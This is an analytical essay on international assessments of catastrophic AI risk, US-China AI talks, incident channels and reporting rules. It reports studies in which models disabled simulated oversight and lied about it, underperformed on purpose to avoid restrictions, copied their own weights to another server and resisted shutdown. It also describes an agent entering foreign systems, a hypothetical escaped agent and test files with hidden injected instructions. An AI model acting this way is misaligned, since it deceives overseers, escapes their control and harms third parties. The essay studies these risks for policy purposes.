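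The evidence behind the two accounts is similar. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which models that were told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored lower on ability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to a new server. But Bengio and colleagues add that models usually fail at such behaviour in basic ways or get caught. Models also could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, which they would need to do to spread by themselves.

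The United Nations panel also cites models that lied and cheated to avoid being shut down, and models that recognised tests. Its discussion of loss of control does not mention the clumsy failures or the experts who think the scenario is implausible. The panel gives examples of questions on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, energy use and biological misuse. Loss of control is not among the examples, though the panel does not present them as a complete list.

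The UN panel wrote five months later, when AI was more capable, but this does not seem to explain its firmer tone, because the studies it cites on deception and on models recognising when they are being tested date from 2024 and 2025. The panel had less space for the subject, and writers often cut qualifications first when they have to be brief.

The account by Bengio and colleagues is probably more useful to a sceptical government. It traces the disagreement to three questions: how capable AI will become, whether it will tend to use its abilities against people's intentions, and where people will deploy it. Two rivals could work out which of these they disagree about and look for evidence on it, which would be harder with a general statement that the risk is growing.

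Neither group gives loss of control a probability or a formal level of confidence. A probability would be hard to defend, since nobody has records of past cases. But the climate panel's confidence scale doesn't require one. A statement such as "low confidence, because experts disagree about future abilities" would at least make clear how reliable the group considers the claim.

### Which governments take part

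When the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts came before the General Assembly in February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour, 2 against and 2 abstentions. The other 72 member states did not vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

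The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The panel had not yet published any scientific findings, so her objection was to the institution itself.

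The panel cannot regulate anything, and its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Its members did not keep strictly to this mandate in July, when they wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" and called a UN-based platform a promising place for talks between governments and AI developers. A government that suspected the panel would lead to regulation could cite both passages as evidence.

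Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for handling evidence and disagreements.

China has taken part in all three efforts in some form. It nominated an adviser to the International AI Safety Report, two of the UN panel's members are Chinese, and Chinese companies and universities contributed to the Singapore Consensus. After the UN vote, China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with little AI expertise, as a "core issue". *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), published by China's state news agency Xinhua, reports Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

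China's support for the panel is only weak evidence that its leaders share the concern. China gives up little by supporting it, because the panel's findings aren't binding and it isn't allowed to examine military AI. Supporting the panel also puts China on the side of developing countries while the United States stands apart. A better test is what China has been willing to agree to directly with the United States, which the next section covers.

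The United States nominated an adviser for the first edition of the International AI Safety Report but does not appear on the list of advisers for the second, and it seems to have given no public reason. Russia is not on that list either. Officials from Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the EU contributed to the Singapore Consensus, but none from the US government did.

American experts participate in almost all the international efforts from which their government is absent. Two Americans sit on the UN panel, and American companies reviewed the International AI Safety Report and helped write the Singapore Consensus. An epistemic community across the two countries may therefore be forming, but so far it has only limited support from Washington. The US government's absence matters more than the loss of one vote out of 193, because most leading developers are American and only the US government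 can easily require them to share their evidence.

### Do the reports deserve to be believed?

One criticism of these assessments is that they go out of date within months. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. In July, the UN panel, citing a different measure, expected agents to complete tasks of days or weeks "soon". By December, the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The panel quotes an estimate that the length of task agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows roughly three to eight times in a year, so even a yearly report that was up to date when published would understate it by that factor just before the next one appeared.

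Shorter publications help. The International AI Safety Report issued two updates in late 2025, and the UN panel can publish briefs on single topics. But the Council on Foreign Relations article warns that these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual report.

Some findings also stay true longer than others. The UN panel's statement that nobody can guarantee an agent will follow instructions will remain true until somebody finds a way to guarantee it. Reassuring findings about what AI cannot yet do go out of date as AI improves. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could not sustain the independent action that loss of control would require, and a government still relying on that finding in December would be taking a considerable risk.

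Experts who need to agree may also leave out the worst possibilities. The climate panel's 2007 report is some evidence of this. It projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but that range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the published research offered no good estimate of it. A hurried reader could have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case. The 2021 report handled this better by giving a likely range and adding, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high.

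Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control similarly, including extinction among the possible outcomes and stating that experts disagree about it. Seeking consensus can also lead a report to omit the reassuring view, as happened in the UN panel's account of loss of control. The panel's most serious omission comes from its mandate rather than the need to agree. It may not examine military uses of AI, so it cannot assess an arms race in AI weapons or a state's use of AI to develop biological weapons.

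Many of the same people also worked on more than one of these projects. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee. Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper, lead writers of the Singapore Consensus, also worked on the International AI Safety Report. At least two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to that report. The panel cites the report repeatedly.

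Some overlap is unavoidable because few people know the field well, and it helps keep the vocabulary consistent. But it also makes agreement between the three efforts weaker evidence than it seems, because people who rely on the same colleagues and papers can all miss the same danger. A government that wants an independent opinion should ask experts who took no part in the three efforts, perhaps including some who think the fears are exaggerated.

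The UN panel's financial ties raise a related doubt. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' article, four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Members serve in a personal capacity, and a panel without anyone from industry would know less about how companies build AI systems. Such links give a government that dislikes the panel's findings an easy reason to ignore them, though they do not show that any finding is wrong, and it is not obvious which way they would bias the panel.

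A harder problem is that AI companies hold much of the evidence. Climate scientists can use temperature records and satellite data that anyone may examine, but private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and the UN panel writes that government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share. The panel's job is to review existing research, so it cannot demand more. If it had wanted to assess the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found, it would have had only the companies' joint statement and the government's advice.

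Independent testing partly addresses this. Bengio and colleagues use results from Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers, and many of the experiments on deception are public. But outsiders can usually test only models that a company has released or agreed to share, so an assessment is likely to be weakest on the newest and most capable models, where a warning would be most valuable.

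Some critics fear that rich countries' concerns will crowd out those of poorer ones. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) expected the UN's rules on geographic balance to make representation fairer but not fully equitable, and said that meetings in Geneva and New York would create travel costs and visa problems. Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion* reported that the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 had warned that inclusion might be only symbolic.

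Despite the fear that poorer countries' problems would be ignored, the preliminary report discusses at length countries without computing power and languages that AI handles badly. In one example, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The report also connects these problems to safety, since models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data.

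The UN panel gives catastrophic risk less space than Bengio and colleagues do. Bengio and colleagues have an eight-page section on loss of control, while the panel covers it in a few scattered passages. This is partly deliberate, because Bengio and colleagues narrowed their second edition to emerging risks to complement the panel's broader work. But it means that the fullest joint account of catastrophic AI risk comes from a project to which the United States, Russia and most African, Asian and Latin American governments nominated no adviser.

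## What have the United States and China agreed about AI risk?

The United States voted against the UN's AI panel, but it has been willing to discuss AI with China directly. President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The US government said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese government said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued for the UN as the main forum for governing AI. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

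Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on one point, affirming in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required little of either government, since neither had announced any other plan. Neither can check whether the other is keeping the commitment, and it doesn't cover AI systems that might wrongly warn a human commander of incoming missiles. But both governments published the same commitment, so each can at least press the other to keep it.

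### The unofficial dialogues

Some accounts credit an unofficial dialogue with preparing the Lima sentence. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together former officials, retired officers and researchers to discuss AI and national security. The participants can try out a proposal without committing their governments and report back on which wording the other side would tolerate.

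China also faced official pressure. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar nuclear commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. The unofficial talks may have made the promise easier for China to accept, but it is hard to say whether they were necessary.

A second series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading scientists from China and the West, among them Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. They met in England in October 2023 and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing, in March 2024, they proposed five "red lines". No AI system should:

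- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines

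The scientists who met in Venice that September asked governments to agree on incident reporting and contingency plans. Two years later, the United States and China announced an incident channel. This is weak evidence that the scientists influenced them, because the governments could have got the idea from the Cold War hotline. Adopting the red lines would be stronger evidence, since they are more distinctive, but neither government has done so.

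### Two names for one dialogue

Official talks resumed under President Trump, who visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Stanford University's DigiChina project asked specialists about the visit in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, and described the potential of the newly announced channels as uncertain.

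The next step came during trade negotiations in New York on 20 September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent said the meeting was successful and focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism.

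Finance and trade officials are an odd choice to handle talks on AI risk. They meet often and have their leaders' attention, which the Geneva delegations mostly lacked. But they do not run laboratories or defend computer networks, and they may be tempted to bargain over AI safety as they do over tariffs. A trade quarrel could also interrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

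Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel (a direct line for warning each other of a serious technical event). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains Beijing's text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's text.

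| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese text does not use the term, so the two governments' public accounts differ on whether they agreed on a name. Both names probably mean the same thing, because Trump adopted his out of dislike for the word "AI". But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who read it that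 way could decide that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident" and therefore not use the line.

The Chinese and American militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. It quoted Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable. Bessent, by contrast, said in a speech that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between their countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). If so, the AI arrangements may not outlast their leadership.

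### What each side wants to discuss

Bessent gave that speech in New York on 10 November, a week before he left for Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and that he confirmed the plan for a direct channel for serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that one aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In September, he had also named runaway agents among the main risks on which the two sides wanted a common view, according to Sing Tao's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

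Beijing's official summary lists no such topics. The nearest thing to a Chinese agenda is *中美11月人工智能對話谈什么* ("What will the November AI dialogue discuss?"), a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television. Its writer had spoken to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations and named three possible subjects:

1. a shared way to classify and grade AI risks, starting with what counts as a "major risk"
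2. which incidents the two sides must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if one of them fails to report
3. a broader setting for AI governance, in which China takes full part and more countries have a say

Bessent's list mostly covers what companies do before they release a model, while the Chinese commentary mostly covers definitions and duties that governments would owe each other. The two lists complement each other in principle, because a government that knows how its rival tests models can better judge a warning about one. But the two sides could also spend the talks arguing over what to discuss first. In an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri took a position nearer to Bessent's, proposing that the next topic be what developers must do before releasing a system.

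### Did the November round take place?

As of 5 December 2026, neither government appears to have announced a November session of the dialogue or any result from one. On 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen opened, they had not given a date for the session, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A caption to Abiri's article, published on 24 November, still described the next round as set for November.

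Officials may have talked in Shenzhen, where Bessent accompanied Trump, without announcing it. In September, though, China's Commerce Ministry disclosed the New York talks on AI within four days. The longer silence this time suggests that there was no formal session, or that there was one but it produced nothing either side wanted to announce.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

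The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and counted this among the main achievements of the trip, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention it. Bessent said in one description of the agreement that a human must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another that no "major military operation" may begin without one. Only the first version would cover a ship's automatic defence against an incoming missile. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

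The Lima sentence was narrower than the Shenzhen pledge, but both governments published it. The only evidence for the pledge so far is one American official's description, and Chinese commanders may never have seen it.

### A warning about an escaped agent

The incident channel is the most practical measure the two countries have agreed on. According to the political scientist Christopher LaRoche, its weakness is that they have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. EconoTimes, which summarised his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, added that the two countries have not said publicly who would staff the channel.

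LaRoche draws a comparison with Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow, and their history supports him. The two governments opened a hotline in 1963, but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Either side can also refuse a call. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

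AI agents have already entered foreign systems by accident. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, and neither government had much reason to suspect an attack.

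Suppose the same thing happens between rivals. On a Friday night an American company is testing an agent, which leaves its test environment, breaks into the computers of a Chinese provincial health authority and copies a file of passwords. Chinese security staff trace the intrusion to the United States on Saturday. The company notices on Monday and tells its government, which sends a warning that evening. If Chinese officials are to read the message as news of an accident, the two sides must already agree on several things:

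| What they must agree on | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Whether an intrusion without damage counts | The Americans see no serious loss and do not call. The scientists' red line on cyberattacks would not settle the matter, because it requires serious harm. |
| When the time for reporting starts | The Americans count from Monday, when the company noticed, and the Chinese from Friday, so a prompt warning looks three days late. |
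| Who sends and receives warnings | The message reaches a trade official while the cyber defenders prepare a response. |
| What a warning contains | The Chinese learn that "an incident" occurred, but not which machines the agent entered or whether it is still running. |
| How the receiver can check it | The Chinese have only the word of the government they suspect. |
| What each side does next | The Americans delete the agent to be safe, and the Chinese conclude that they have destroyed the evidence. |
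| What "accident" excuses | A spy agency starts to describe its failed operations as tests. |

A hypothetical example shows how much a warning's contents matter. Before any warning arrives, Chinese officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that the intrusion was an accident. They expect that the United States would send a warning 80 per cent of the time after a real accident, since companies sometimes fail to notice one, and a false warning 20 per cent of the time after a deliberate attack, since a short message is easy to send. A warning then raises the chance of an accident to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 per cent, so the officials still think they are probably under attack.

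Now suppose that a valid warning must include the agent's activity logs and a list of everything it copied. An attacker would rarely hand these over, so the officials expect an attacker to send a false warning only 2 per cent of the time. With the same telephone line, the chance of an accident after a warning rises to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.018), or about 82 per cent.

The stricter rule also has a drawback. If no warning comes, the chance that the incident was an accident falls from 10 per cent to about 2, because the officials expected an honest government to call. So if a company failed to notice that its own agent had escaped, its government would look guiltier than if there were no channel. The two sides could reduce this problem by letting the victim call first to ask, and by allowing a fixed time for an answer.

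Full logs might also reveal how the agent works and what it can do, which is a reason for American officials to resist the stricter rule. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. The times of the intrusion and the addresses of the machines involved would probably qualify, and defenders need those first.

### Do the two governments believe in the same danger?

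An incident channel is of little use to a government unless it believes its own laboratories could cause a disaster. Some recent Chinese statements suggest that this belief is growing in China. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

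The Party was willing to publish an essay in *Qiushi* under its own name, which is fairly good evidence that some people near the top take loss of control seriously. China trails the United States and would gain from persuading it to be cautious, but the essay was written in Chinese for Party officials, and propaganda meant for Americans would more naturally appear in English. The essay does not show that anyone has told a Chinese laboratory to slow down.

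The American signals conflict more openly. Bessent speaks of shared risks and wants humans in command. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said then that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might "control or stifle" AI but also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He seems to consider AI's dangers real but smaller than the danger of losing the AI race.

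Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against the "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. This contradicts the premise that no state can make itself safe by being ahead. A lead may well help against hackers who use weaker models, but it does not protect against an accident in the leading laboratory, which is the kind of event the channel is meant for reporting.

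Each government also suspects the other of using AI policy to gain an advantage. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of copying American models, and intellectual property was expected to be as prominent as AI risk at the September summit, according to Asia Times (2026). On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, according to AsiaOne. The same day, when a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, China News Service reported.

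Two governments that distrust each other can both fear a runaway AI agent while still fighting over chips, but their distrust affects how each hears the other's warnings. Asia Times described Chinese commentators who thought Washington had sought the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. To someone who holds that view, an American warning about an unsafe Chinese model would sound like another attempt to hold China back.

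### Do the talks help a rival or serve as cover?

American critics have the opposite suspicion, that talks help China. They argue that officials who explain how American laboratories test their models may reveal what the models can do, and that Beijing can demand weaker chip controls in return for its cooperation. They also object that a dialogue lets China look responsible while it catches up. Critics can point to the 2015 agreement in which Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking and set up a hotline for disputes about cybercrime. By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the promise.

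In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, an October 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs*, former American officials Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison called for the United States and China to discuss the risks of AI. Kissinger had negotiated missile limits with the Soviet Union, and Allison had been an assistant secretary of defense. They argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had limited the most dangerous parts of their competition without giving up the rest. They wanted Biden and Xi to tell each other privately how they saw the risks of AI and what they were doing about them, and scientists from both countries to advise them afterwards.

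Their comparison is imperfect because satellites cannot count AI agents the way they could count missile silos. But events since then support one of their points, that governments can talk without making concessions. The Biden administration tightened its chip controls two weeks after the Lima meeting, and the Trump administration did the same in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent insists that the military pledge has "nothing to do with competition".

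The fear that the agreement will help a rival is also premature, because the published terms do not require either country to disclose anything. That concern would become more serious if the two countries began exchanging tests for dangerous abilities. The charge that the agreement provides cover is harder to dismiss, and it applies to Washington as much as to Beijing, since both governments have claimed credit for a channel without telling the public who will answer it. They could share that without revealing anything about their models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

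## What must be added before a common understanding makes anyone safer?

Two governments can agree completely about a danger without making anyone safer. One may cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, or lack the means to keep its promise. The International Health Regulations gave states until 2012 to build basic systems for detecting and reporting outbreaks, but two years later only about a third had reported finishing. Governments may also disagree about who should pay. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and is worth 8 to each of two states. Both know it is worth having, but either would lose 2 by paying for it alone, so each waits for the other.

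Governments miss even easy obligations. The Paris climate agreement required its 194 parties to submit new plans by February 2025, but Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that only 57 had done so by September.

States have to know what counts as cheating before they can catch it, and agree on what they are paying for before they can split the cost. Shared understanding helps with both, but it does not remove the temptation to cheat or supply the money. Much of what is missing is practical, beginning with tests that give the same result in different countries.

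### Does the same test give the same result?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members that work on this together. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego, where Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

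The first joint test, in late 2024, was deliberately easy. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their scores out of 100:

| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
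|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The mathematics scores differed at first because the institutes' software extracted answers from the model's text in different ways and allowed it different lengths of reasoning. The three teams exchanged code, read the transcripts together and largely closed the gap. Although nobody had made a mistake, the reading scores continued to differ because the Americans had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the others gave it basic instructions.

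Differences this large would matter in an agreement. If governments had promised to hold back any model that scored above 80 on a test of some dangerous skill, and the results had differed as the reading scores did, the United States would have held the model back while Britain and Singapore allowed its release.

The institutes found the fault in the mathematics test by showing each other everything, which is easy when they are allies and the test is school arithmetic. UK AISI reports that for tests about germs or hacking, Canada's institute recommends that evaluators explain their methods but withhold sensitive details. Rivals would therefore have trouble finding the cause of a disagreement on the tests that matter most. They might instead practise on harmless tests until their software gave matching results, and then each run the secret test on that same software.

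A second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third and largest exercise tested AI agents. The United States is not listed as a participant in either exercise, although the testers used an American version of one set of hacking tasks.

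For *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), testers gave two agents tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information, in nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. The testers found that they had to agree beforehand on what counted as a failure. Otherwise, if an agent sent a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name, they might disagree about whether that was a leak or help.

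UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* also tried using other AI models as judges, since human grading is slow and expensive. The two judges disagreed with human graders on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks, and they were more lenient in most languages. A government that relied on such a judge would tend to think agents safer than its own experts would.

In the hacking part of the exercise, British, European and Australian testers ran two models on 119 tasks. Changing the agents' instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference, but the choice of task set made a very large one. Faults in the test computers turned up in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may understate what the agents could do. Published accounts of this work also disagree about which model did worse when testers made its output more random. Seah and colleagues report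 that it was Model E, but according to UK AISI's summary it was Model F.

In 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good practice, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and get a model's best performance. The exercises show that allied institutes can get nearly the same result from a simple test once they have compared their code. The exercises have not yet shown this for tests of dangerous abilities, or with China taking part.

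### What can outsiders establish about one developer?

Matching scores would still not show whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models pose little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic considers it unlikely that the models have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely that they have an unnoticed, severe misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It also concedes that the models may conceal abilities better, and recognise tests more often, than it believes.

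In October, three researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They considered the company's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic monitored its models less well than outsiders would have assumed.

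The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

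A Chinese official reading those pages sees the conclusions without most of the evidence, and has to trust both an American company and an American reviewer. Chinese laboratories would presumably withhold similar material from an American reader.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that they had slowed some training to improve safety, and people in the industry began to discuss outside checks on promises to go slower. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught a model to do well on them. Her objection applies less to narrower facts. Inspectors may still be able to tell whether a company ran the monitoring it promised, even if they cannot tell whether its model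 is safe.

### What should states report, and how quickly?

States can warn each other about events without agreeing on how to measure the underlying risk. Nuclear safety and public health both have rules for such warnings, and governments wrote most of them after someone had kept quiet about an event. The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had found fallout on their shoes. Within five months, governments adopted a convention on early notification.

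| Rule | What a state must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Early notification convention, 1986 | An accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | "Forthwith" |
| International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale | Events at level 2 or above, by voluntary practice | 24 hours |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Any of four named diseases, or an event that meets two of four criteria | 48 hours to assess, then 24 to notify |

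The international scale for nuclear events runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. It lets officials in different countries quickly understand how bad an event is, but the final rating can take weeks. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, and took a month to raise it to 7.

The health rules handle uncertainty better. Apart from the named diseases, such as smallpox, officials ask four questions:

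- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A state that answers yes to any two of the questions must notify the World Health Organization, even if nobody knows what caused the event. A similar rule would suit AI. If a company's agent got into foreign computers, its government could answer yes to "unusual" and "crosses borders" within an hour, long before anyone knew how much damage the agent had done.

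Countries have not always met the health deadlines. The WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020, and China took two days to reply instead of the required one. Countries can also be penalized for reporting honestly. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A state that expects sanctions or new chip controls after admitting to an AI accident has the same reason to hesitate, so a reporting agreement probably needs a promise from the other states about how they will respond.

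*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, proposes that AI companies report serious incidents within about 72 hours. It takes the deadline from a New York law; California allows 15 days, or 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger. Companies would report the theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards, deception that gets round safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and significant loss of control.

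The article compares its 72-hour reporting deadline with existing practice in nuclear power and public health. That limit matches the health rules only if a state uses all the time allowed for both assessment and notification, and the nuclear deadlines are shorter. It would also let a company wait three days to report an escaped agent, which is a long time for software.

"Behaviour outside intended limits" is too broad as well. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and stray in one of every thousand, it would have to file 1,000 reports a day, and the important one would be hard to find. One public database that Finke cites recorded 370 AI incidents in all of 2025, 211 of them caused by malicious people. A useful threshold would produce a number of reports between those figures, and states would have to set it together.

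Reporting also does little good if nobody knows what the others will do next. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention. They cover when a company will hold back a model, but hardly mention how it will work with governments and other companies if prevention fails. Companies have little reason to fill this gap, because a company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. Vague plans also leave managers more room to bargain with regulators and rivals.

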